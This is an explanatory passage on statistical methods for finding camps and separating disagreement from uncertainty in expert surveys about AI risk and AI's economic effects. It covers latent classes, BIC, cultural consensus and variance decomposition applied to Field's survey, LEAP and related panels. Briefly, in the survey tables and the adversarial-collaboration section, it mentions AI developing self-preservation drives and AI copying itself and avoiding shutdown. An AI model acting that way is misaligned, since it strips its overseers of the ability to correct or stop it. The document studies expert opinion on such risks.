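The same applies to experts. All nine of Field's statements concern advanced AI and its dangers, so any groups they revealed would be based on opinions about that subject. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their single biggest worry in their own words. Malicious use, the most common topic, came up in only 10.6% of answers, alignment and control in 4%, and existential risk in 3%. Researchers may divide over whether AI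 is a tool or an agent when a survey asks about it, but that may not be the main way their views on AI differ.

Gaussian mixtures are more flexible than k-means. They extend the one-or-two-bell-curves test for the date of full automation to several questions at once:

f(x) = Σₖ πₖ × N(x; μₖ, Sₖ)

Here x is one person's list of answers, πₖ is the share of people in group k, and N is a bell curve in several dimensions. Its center μₖ is the group's average answers, and Sₖ describes how widely and in which directions the members' answers vary. The model assigns each person a probability of belonging to each group, so someone halfway between two centers might have a 50% chance of belonging to either. The method suits numerical answers, such as log-odds or dates, better than ratings of agreement on a five-point scale.

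Latent class analysis is designed for answers in categories. It assumes that people belong to hidden classes and that within a class, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. The probability of a particular set of answers to J questions is

P(x₁, …, x_J) = Σₖ πₖ × P(x₁ | k) × … × P(x_J | k)

where πₖ is again the share of people in class k, and P(x₁ | k) is the probability that a member of that class gives answer x₁ to the first question.

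Suppose 60% of experts belong to a relaxed class and 40% to a worried class. In the relaxed class, 70% agree that the risks are overstated and 60% agree that people can always turn AI off. In the worried class, 10% agree with each. The share of all experts who agree with both is then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.252 + 0.004 = 25.6%

The probability that an expert agrees with both statements is 0.256, of which 0.252 comes from the relaxed class, so someone who agrees with both has a 98% chance of belonging to that class. By the same calculation, someone who disagrees with both has an 82% chance of belonging to the worried class. Answers to the two statements have a correlation of 0.29 across all experts, although they are unrelated within each class.

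The software searches for the class shares and answer probabilities that best fit the data, and it can get stuck on a poor solution. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of attitudes in Latin America, therefore used 20 random starting points for each number of classes from one to ten. It then assigned each respondent to their most probable class. This is common practice, but it makes classes look more distinct than they are, because someone with a 51% chance of belonging to a class counts the same as someone with a 99% chance.

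### How many groups?

For mixtures and latent classes, analysts often choose the number of groups with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = m × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

where m is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of people, and L is the likelihood. For nine statements with five possible answers each, a model with one class has 36 quantities to estimate and a model with two has 73. With Field's 111 respondents, the second class would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 87 to justify itself. A survey of this size could support two classes only if they were very different, and it has little hope of distinguishing three from four.

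For k-means, analysts often use the silhouette. Let a be a person's average distance from the other members of their own group, and b their average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The person's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A person's silhouette score is close to 1 if they are deep inside a well-separated group, about 0 if they are on the border, and negative if they seem to be in the wrong group. The analyst picks the number of groups that gives the highest average score.

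For the imaginary panel in which five experts say 10% and five say 30%, the average silhouette is exactly 1. But if we split the panel of ten evenly spaced experts in half, the average is still 0.56, and by a popular rule of thumb anything above 0.5 indicates a reasonable structure. The silhouette can't show that there is only one group, because it is defined only for two or more.

The gap statistic can. It measures how tightly people cluster around their centers and compares this with how tightly random points, spread evenly over the same range, would cluster around theirs:

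Gap(k) = average of ln(W*ₖ) − ln(Wₖ)

Here Wₖ is the total squared distance from the centers in the real data, and W*ₖ is the same total in a random data set. The analyst chooses the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus a margin for chance. If dividing people into two groups improves the fit no more than it does for the random points, the analyst chooses one group.

### Classes or a continuum

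BIC can also select a single class, but this is of limited use because a one-class model assumes that responses to the statements are unrelated, so any real correlation counts against it. Given enough respondents, BIC will select two or more classes even if experts differ only along one smooth scale of concern. The extra classes just divide that scale into steps, such as low, medium and high concern.

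The right comparison is between a model with classes and a model with a continuous trait. The continuous model averages over every possible level of the trait instead of adding up a few classes. For each statement, a standard version estimates how strongly the trait affects the answer and where the four cut-offs between the five answers lie. Nine statements therefore require 45 estimates, 28 fewer than the two-class model needs. With 111 people, BIC would favor the two-class model only if its log-likelihood were more than 66 higher than the continuous model's.

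Comparing a model that sorts experts into classes with one that places them along continuous traits requires the full set of answers, because correlations alone may not distinguish the two. For numerical answers, two classes can produce exactly the same correlations as one continuous trait, and three classes can produce the same correlations as two traits. The models differ in the rest of the pattern, such as how many people lie in the middle.

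Comparing the classes' answers gives a rougher clue. Two classes may be higher and lower parts of one scale if one is more concerned than the other on every statement, but a single scale is not enough if each is more concerned on some statements. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four classes among 5,255 US adults. The "Extreme Alarm" class was the most worried about AI and the most distrustful, but its opinion of AI driving was only intermediate. This is evidence for at least two scales, but not for a gap dividing people into separate groups.

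### Five classes of AI scientists

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) applies latent class analysis to a survey of 2,199 AI scientists at US institutions. The scientists rated, in March and April 2022, how likely AI was to bring four benefits (a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism) and four harms (more inequality, too much power for some people, threats to liberty and lost jobs). The response rate was 8%.

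Bao chose five classes because that model had the lowest BIC and made theoretical sense. The largest class was "ambivalent", with high ratings for both benefits and risks. "Supportive" scientists saw high benefits and lower risks, and "skeptical" scientists saw the reverse. Scientists in the two small remaining classes gave low or middling ratings to both.

These scientists' ratings of risks and benefits were almost unrelated, so a single line from enthusiasts to worriers doesn't describe them well. If we treat each class as either high or low on each scale, 64% of scientists were high on benefits and 62% were high on risks. If the two scales were unrelated, we would expect about 40% of scientists (64% × 62%) to be high on both.

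| | Bao's classes | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits, high risks (ambivalent) | 41% | 40% |
| High benefits, lower risks (supportive) | 23% | 24% |
| Lower benefits, high risks (skeptical) | 21% | 22% |
| Lower on both (two small classes) | 15% | 14% |

The match is so close that the classes may be little more than arbitrary divisions of two separate scales. It doesn't prove that opinion varies smoothly along each scale, since two real but unrelated divisions would produce the same shares. But the results don't require a gap between ambivalent scientists and those in neighboring classes.

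The version of the study that Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published in 2025 suggests that some of the boundaries are arbitrary. O'Donovan and colleagues report that it applied latent profile analysis, a form of Gaussian mixture, to the same survey. The ambivalent share stayed at 41%, but the skeptical share fell from 21% to 9.5%, and the "ambiguous" share (middling ratings) rose from 9% to 28.8%. The indifferent class shrank from 6% to 0.2%, or about five people. The published version counted 2,352 respondents, 153 more than before, but that increase is too small to cause changes of this size. Anyone quoting the share of AI scientists who are skeptics should therefore say which method produced it.

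Bao's survey doesn't directly test Field's two worldviews, because none of the eight items mentions AI that escapes human control. It does show that even a large survey with a proper sorting method can leave much unsettled.

### Looking for a shared answer key

Cultural consensus theory starts by comparing people instead of questions. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in the 1980s for anthropologists who ask members of a community questions, such as which illnesses are contagious, without knowing the locally accepted answers. If everyone draws on the same body of beliefs, their answers should resemble each other because they all resemble a shared "answer key", though some people will know the key better than others.

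To test this, the analyst measures how similarly each pair of people answered all the questions. Factor analysis then finds the patterns that best explain the similarities. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the similarity it accounts for. By the usual rule, there is one shared culture if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody has a clearly negative score on the first pattern.

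Suppose a panel has 20 experts, and any two members of the same camp have a correlation of 0.5 across the questions.

| Panel | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Two camps of 10, correlation of 0.1 between them | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Two camps of 10, correlation of 0.3 between them | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Camps of 18 and 2, correlation of 0.1 between them | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.6 |

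The rule correctly rejects a single culture for the second panel. But it accepts one for the third, where the camps agree on more of the questions, and for the fourth, where one camp is very small. A ratio above three means that one answer key explains most of the agreement, which can be true even when there is a real split over a few questions or a minority has different beliefs.

Field's respondents would probably answer alike for reasons unrelated to the two worldviews. Most of them agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (mean 3.92) and disagreed that safety work wastes time (mean 2.17). Shared answers like these raise the first eigenvalue even if people are sharply divided over the off switch. Nine statements are also too few for this method, because the correlation between two people would depend on nine pairs of answers and have a standard error of about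 0.35.

### Professions as groups

Murphy and colleagues compared four professions in LEAP (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals) on 68 forecasts from 14 questions. The six possible pairs of professions gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Chance alone would produce about 20, so 32 would be slightly too many to attribute to chance if the comparisons were independent. But they are far from independent, because the same people gave several forecasts on each question, and an unusual group of economists would differ from the others repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues reasonably call the result similar to chance. They also acknowledge that the professional groups are smaller than the full panel, so the tests could miss moderate differences.

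Profession explains little in Bao's survey too. Once Bao accounted for demographics, values and attention to news, scientists' fields and collaborations explained only another 0.7% of the variance in perceived risks and 0.2% in perceived benefits.

Field's safety researchers seem to be an exception. The table shows the mean agreement in each profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
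|---|---|---|---|
| AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, as we would expect from LEAP. Safety researchers were much less likely to think that the risks are overstated or that an off switch would always work. But the safety researchers' means are all multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from just seven people, most of them from the same fellowship. The difference between safety researchers and academics on self-preservation drives, the belief most central to the "agent" view, could easily be due to chance.

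These seven safety researchers also affect the network diagram. A small group that differs from everyone else on two statements raises the correlation between those statements, even if answers to them are unrelated within each group. For "overstated" and "turn off", the safety researchers contribute about 0.13 to the correlation, roughly half the 0.25 required for a line in the diagram. With fewer of them in the sample, some of the lines might disappear.

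The same problem affects Field's suggestion that scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated. Safety researchers know such terms and worry more, so they probably account for part of the correlation. Any correlation that remains could arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

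The results from LEAP and Field's survey are compatible. LEAP's comparison did not treat safety researchers as a separate profession. Its 68 forecasts also concern how fast AI will advance and spread, not how dangerous it is, and two professions can expect the same progress but disagree about whether it will end well.

Groups with different values may have similar opinions of AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) sorted members of the public in many countries into profiles by their social values, without using the question about AI. The profiles explained only 0.7% of the variance in whether people viewed AI favorably.

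### Two camps by recruitment

The two clearest groups in research on AI risk come from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the XPT, and recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the project's funder and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

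At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. A histogram of these answers would have two well-separated clusters, which any test for camps would probably detect.

But the clusters exist because the institute chose participants for their disagreement. Suppose 1% of experts worldwide agree with the concerned group, another 1% agree with the sceptics, and the other 98% fall in between. The project could still have recruited the same 22 people and got the same answers as if the whole field were split evenly between the two views. Its results therefore can't show how common either view is, or whether there is a gap between them.

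The project is most valuable for what it found about why the participants disagreed. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. Participants searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best they found was evaluators concluding that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents was about 22.7 points apart, and learning whether this had happened would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

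More of the disagreement concerned the long run, including how soon AI will far surpass people and whether killing everyone would be difficult for it. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived.

Even these hand-picked opponents gave fairly similar forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, a category that included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

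## Two panels on AI's effects: separating disagreement between experts from each expert's uncertainty

The surveys of catastrophe risk in the earlier sections asked each expert for a single probability. Two recent projects also asked for ranges, on subjects such as economic growth and the use of AI at work. Researchers can use those ranges to calculate how much of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty.

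### The two panels

The first report on LEAP, by Murphy and colleagues, came out in November 2025 and covers three monthly surveys. At least one of these was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate can win prizes. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, so Murphy and colleagues gave those with ties less weight, which hardly changed the results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents the fourth survey, and the ninth produced the catastrophe estimates quoted earlier.

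*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fewer experts at much greater length. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, as did 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 3% of the experts invited completed it. Respondents gave one overall forecast for each outcome and separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated how likely each scenario was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

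### From three answers to a distribution

LEAP asks each expert for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the medians across experts were 9%, 18% and 28%, respectively.

Suppose one expert gave exactly these answers, and so sees a 25% chance of a share below 9%, a 50% chance of one below 18%, and a 25% chance of one above 28%. Calculating a variance requires a complete distribution, so Murphy and colleagues fit a standard curve to the three points. For quantities between 0% and 100%, they use the beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters. With parameters of 1.5 and 6, it puts 24%, 52% and 75% of the probability below the expert's three answers, close to the intended 25%, 50% and 75%. This curve has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. It also implies a 3.5% chance that AI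 will assist more than half of all work hours, although the expert answered no question about that.

The next step combines the individual curves into a pooled distribution. This is the distribution that results from picking an expert at random, drawing one outcome from that expert's curve, and repeating this many thousands of times. The outcomes vary both because the experts differ and because each expert is unsure. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%.

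A pooled distribution is a way to measure variation, not necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that even if every expert is well calibrated, a pool of their forecasts will not be. Experts are well calibrated if, for example, events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time.

### The law of total variance

The variance of a pooled distribution splits exactly into two parts. If Y is the outcome and I is the expert picked at random, then

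Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

The first term, within-forecaster uncertainty, is the average variance of the experts' individual distributions. The second, between-forecaster disagreement, is the variance of those distributions' means. For example, if one expert's distribution has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and another's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the average variance is (36 + 64)/2 = 50. The means are each 5 points from their midpoint, so their variance is 25. The total variance is 75, and disagreement accounts for a third of it.

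The second term depends only on the means. If one expert is certain of 20% and another thinks that 0% and 40% are equally likely, the formula gives zero disagreement, even though their beliefs are very different. Measures that compare whole distributions, such as those based on entropy, can detect this difference.

Across all the LEAP questions that asked for percentiles, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and uncertainty for 49%. For work hours in 2030, the figures were 47% and 53%. The work-hours forecasts varied much more for later years, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030. Uncertainty grew from a standard deviation of about 4.6 points to 16, but disagreement grew faster, from about 3.4 to 15, so uncertainty's share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%.

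If the experts came to agree completely on the mean for 2030 and each remained as unsure as before, the standard deviation of the forecast would fall from 22 points to 16. That is a drop of about a quarter, not half, because the shares refer to variance, which uses squared distances.

The split also varied by question. Disagreement between experts made up a larger share of the variance in forecasts of how much of the revenue from newly approved drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. That share was 59% for 2027 and 2030 and fell to 52% for 2040, whereas for work hours it rose as the horizon lengthened.

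### Two forecasters and two scenarios

Experts might disagree about economic growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance into four parts, and illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters predicting GDP growth for 2030.

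| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The calculation goes as follows:

1. *Average growth in each scenario.* The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A supplies four fifths of that probability, so average growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. Forecaster A supplies two fifths of the remaining probability, so average growth otherwise is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The two averages are 5.36 points apart, and the square of that gap is 28.7.
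2. *Uncertainty about growth within a scenario.* This is the average of the squared standard deviations, 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
3. *Disagreement about growth within a scenario.* The forecasters' means have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64 under rapid progress and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.04 otherwise. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.
4. *Uncertainty about which scenario will happen.* For a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability p, this is p(1 − p) times the squared gap. The average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9 is 0.165, and 0.165 × 28.7 = 4.74.
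5. *Disagreement about which scenario will happen.* The probabilities of 40% and 10% have a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, and 0.0225 × 28.7 = 0.65.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.65 | 11% |

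These forecasters fit Cunningham's description. They disagree more about whether rapid progress will happen (11%) than about what effects it would have (3.1%). But they are so unsure which scenario will happen that both kinds of disagreement are a small part of the total.

### What the real forecasters disagreed about

The survey results look very different from the example. The table gives the combined share of the total variance that comes from the two kinds of disagreement.

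| Outcome | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16.4% | 19.7% | 14.8% | 31.5% |
| Labor force participation | 11.8% | 39.9% | 15.7% | 62.4% |
| Median household income | 7.0% | 32.1% | 12.5% | 33.1% |
| Unemployment | 15.5% | 25.4% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 14.3% | 19.1% | 16.6% | 18.4% |

In every row, the share is higher for 2050 than for 2030. Superforecasters showed the same pattern except on unemployment, where the share barely changed. The share can rise even when experts are less sure about 2050. For labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), economists' uncertainty rose from a standard deviation of about 3.7 points to 5.2, while disagreement between them tripled, from about 1.4 points to 4.3. Forecasts for 2030 probably start from today's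 figure and have little time to diverge, but by 2050, different views of automation can lead to very different forecasts.

Almost all of the disagreement was about economic effects. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 16.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounted for 0.3%. The share from disagreement about rapid progress never exceeded 0.5% for economists or 0.7% for AI experts, for any outcome or year. Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham, experts differ mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

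Part of the reason is that economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. The published shares imply that average growth in 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise, compared with more than five points in the two-forecaster example. When the gap is that small, people can disagree strongly about how likely the scenario is and still give similar forecasts of growth. Most economists also thought the rapid scenario unlikely. The middle half gave it a probability between 6.7% and 20%, and the mean was 14%.

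Even the greatest possible disagreement about the scenario would not reverse the result for 2030. If 14% of economists were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain that it won't happen, the mean probability would still be 14%. All the variance between scenarios would then count as disagreement about AI, but for GDP growth this variance is only 5.1% of the total, well below 16.1%.

LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026, which provides another check. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the original study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2030.

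Some disagreement about AI progress could be counted in the other categories, because the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Economists were especially divided about slow progress, with the middle half giving it a probability from 17% to 60%. If one economist forecasts lower growth than another because they think slow progress is more likely, the calculation counts the difference as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably small for 2030. Median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so by a rough calculation, this miscounted disagreement would make up about 2% of the variance.

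The results for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two experts can both assume moderate progress by 2030 but disagree about whether AI will be able to do nearly any job by 2040. The calculation counts this as disagreement about economics too. Such differences could explain much of the AI experts' disagreement about labor force participation in 2050, since disagreement within the combined slow and moderate scenario accounts for 52% of the total variance. The evidence against Cunningham is therefore good for 2030 but much weaker for 2050.

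Karger and colleagues note that respondents may have pictured different versions of each scenario, because each covers several abilities, from research to robotics. They think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also acknowledge that the sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could still be right about the dispute between those people and mainstream economists.

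Economists were also less sure about growth in the rapid scenario. The standard deviation of their pooled forecast for 2030 was 1.98 points in that scenario, compared with 1.49 points overall. If economists became convinced that AI was advancing rapidly, the range of their growth forecasts would probably widen.

### Why the two studies' shares differ

Disagreement makes up 51% of the variance in LEAP, compared with 7% to 16% in the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 19% to 40% in their forecasts for 2050. Most of this difference is probably because the two panels were asked about different subjects.

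In the raw answers about work hours in 2030, the middle half of LEAP experts gave medians between 9% and 30%, a range of 21 points. A typical expert's own middle range was 9% to 28%, or 19 points. The spread between experts was about as wide as a typical expert's own uncertainty, so by this rough comparison, disagreement accounts for about half of the variance.

The pattern is different for forecasts of growth. In the economic study, the middle half of experts gave median forecasts for 2030 between 2% and 3%, but a typical expert's own 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 4.1%. If all these distributions were bell curves, disagreement between experts would make up about 27% of the variance. For LEAP's panel, which answered the same question in February 2026, the figure is about 13%. The method is crude (the study's own figure for its experts is 16%), but the results don't suggest that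 LEAP's experts are more divided in general.

Experts seem more divided about new things. GDP growth has decades of history, which the survey displayed prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have relied too heavily on that history. Generative AI had almost no history of use at work, so experts had no common starting point.

The time horizons explain less. Disagreement has a larger share in the economic study's forecasts for 2050 than in those for 2030, but its share is higher in LEAP, even though LEAP's horizons are shorter.

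The two studies also define disagreement a little differently. For the two imaginary forecasters, the simple law of total variance gives disagreement a share of 11.1%, but the two kinds of disagreement in the four-part version add up to 13.8%. The first figure is lower because forecaster A expects higher growth than B in one scenario and lower growth in the other, and these differences partly cancel in their overall means. The four-part method will usually give the higher figure, so the difference in definitions can't explain why the economic study's shares are lower.

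### Tails, outliers and missing people

The choice of curve can change the shares even if the experts' answers stay the same. LEAP collects no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so half of each expert's probability lies where the fitted curve is extrapolated. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there.

A Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom looks similar in the middle to a normal curve with the same quartiles, but its tails are much fatter and its variance is 2.3 times as large. If disagreement and uncertainty each made up half of the total variance with normal curves, switching every expert to the t curve without changing the means would raise uncertainty's share to 70%.

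The economic study asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, which requires less guessing. If the two curves match at those points, the fat-tailed one has 1.8 times the variance of the other, which would still raise uncertainty's share substantially, from 50% to 65%. Asking experts a few more questions about extreme outcomes would help more than improving the formula.

The disagreement term is a variance, so one unusual person can dominate it. If 39 experts expect labor force participation of 60% and one expects 20%, the variance of their means is 39. For comparison, the total variance of the economists' forecasts for 2050 was 45. Karger and colleagues limited the effect of extreme values by raising participation values below 45% to 45% and lowering GDP growth values above 10% to 10%. With the 45% floor, the variance in the example would fall to about 5.5.

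A cap makes the result more stable but removes some real disagreement. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts gave median growth forecasts of 10% or more for 2050. With the cap, a forecast of 30% counts the same as one of 10%, although the gap between them is one of the main disputes about AI and the economy.

The economic study also left some people out of the calculation. Respondents gave a full range for their general forecast and for the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues worked out the slow and moderate scenarios from these. Some people's answers were inconsistent, implying a negative variance for slow and moderate progress. Suppose a forecaster's general forecast for growth is 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their growth forecast under rapid progress is 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. These answers are consistent if the forecaster gives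 rapid progress a 10% chance. At 40%, the general forecast is far too narrow to fit the other answers, and the forecaster has to be left out.

People who think rapid progress is both probable and important are therefore the most likely to be excluded. Leaving them out may lower the share of variance that comes from the scenarios. The main text gives the proportion of economists excluded as 11% to 21%, depending on the question, but an appendix table lists 6% to 16%. For AI experts, the table lists 10% to 30%.

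### When each expert gives a single probability

Researchers can't properly separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty for most estimates of catastrophe, because each expert gives only one number. An expert who is sure the risk is 5% and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 10% would both answer 5%.

One can still put single probabilities into the formula by counting the catastrophe as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who gives it a probability p then has a variance of p(1 − p), and disagreement is the variance of the experts' probabilities. For ESPAI's general question on extinction or disempowerment, the mean is 16.2% and the standard deviation is 23 points, so the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136 and the variance between experts is 0.23² = 0.053. Disagreement would then account for 39% of the total.

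But the "uncertainty" in this calculation is determined entirely by the probabilities, so it adds no new information. It reflects the fact that someone who says 5% doesn't know whether the catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't measure how firmly that person believes in the 5% estimate.

The result is even less useful for very small probabilities. If half of a panel says one in a million and the other half says 1%, their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, but disagreement makes up only 0.5% of the variance. Nearly all the rest is the uncertainty of the people who said 1%.

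A better survey would ask each expert for a range of plausible probabilities or, as LEAP's ninth wave did, for separate probabilities in different scenarios. Scenario probabilities, combined with how likely each expert thinks each scenario is, could show whether experts disagree about how fast AI will advance or about how dangerous it would then be, but not how confident each expert is in those numbers.

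### A test from mathematics

A mathematical result from 2026 bears on one of LEAP's early questions. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2030, the middle half of experts gave between 10% and 50%.

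As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, on September 8, 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Under LEAP's rules, the question resolves only once the Clay institute credibly reports a solution.

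The solution came well before the earliest of the three deadlines, which favors the experts who gave higher probabilities. Under a standard scoring rule, an expert who gave probability p to an event that happens receives a penalty of (1 − p)², so an expert who said 50% for 2030 has a penalty of 0.25 and one who said 10% has a penalty of 0.81. The first expert gave the event five times the probability that the second did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now put odds of five to one on the first being the better guide to this kind of question.

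That is useful evidence but far from proof, because an expert who said 10% may have judged the available evidence well and been unlucky. The result counts more against the tenth of the panel who gave 10% or less for 2040, because they thought a solution unlikely even with 15 years to find it.

One outcome also can't show whether the experts' answers were too far apart. Because their answers ranged from 10% to 50%, the solution revealed something about whom to trust, which it couldn't have done if everyone had said 25%. It doesn't show whether the experts were too unsure, since the question asked each of them for a single probability.

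Judging the spread itself would require many questions on which the same experts disagreed. Suppose the top quarter rated a set of events at 50% and the bottom quarter rated them at 10%. If about half of those events happened, the top quarter would have been right to give higher probabilities than the others. If 30% happened, the top quarter would have been too high and the bottom quarter too low.

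The questions would also have to cover different subjects. AI's gold medal at the 2025 mathematical Olympiad, which the XPT's forecasters also thought unlikely, adds little evidence because whatever made AI better at mathematics probably contributed to both results. The two results suggest that many experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about which experts to trust on jobs or growth.

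## The Survey of Professional Forecasters: entropy and the distance between beliefs

Economists were collecting forecasts with ranges half a century before anyone did so for AI. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in late 1968, people who forecast the economy for a living predict inflation, growth and other variables every quarter. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run the survey since 1990, with about 40 respondents on average.

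Respondents give a single number, or point forecast, for each variable. For inflation and growth, they also fill in a histogram by dividing 100% probability among a list of ranges, or bins. One respondent might put 20% on inflation between 1.5% and 1.9%, 50% on 2.0% to 2.4%, and 30% on 2.5% to 2.9%. The histograms show how unsure each respondent is, so researchers can use them to check whether disagreement among experts is a good substitute for a direct measure of uncertainty.

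### Does disagreement reveal uncertainty?

When economists have had only point forecasts, they have often used the standard deviation of those forecasts to measure uncertainty about inflation. Researchers may be tempted to take the same shortcut with most surveys on AI risk, because each expert gives only one probability.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, pointed out that forecasters can agree closely while each is very unsure, or disagree while each is confident. They studied 80 regular respondents between 1968 and 1981. For inflation, the average respondent's histogram had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points, but the point forecasts had one of only 0.54. Disagreement also varied nearly three times as much from survey to survey as uncertainty did.

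The shortcut could still work if disagreement and uncertainty rose and fell together. The table gives the correlation between them for inflation forecasts. The columns show when respondents made the forecast, relative to the year they were forecasting.

| | Fourth quarter of the year before | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarnowitz and Lambros, standard deviations | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
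| Rich and Tracy, variances | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Rich and Tracy, entropy | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The top row is weak evidence either way, because each figure comes from only 10 to 13 years. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that people who feel unsure may stay close to the prevailing view to avoid a mistake that sets them apart, which would reduce disagreement when uncertainty is high.

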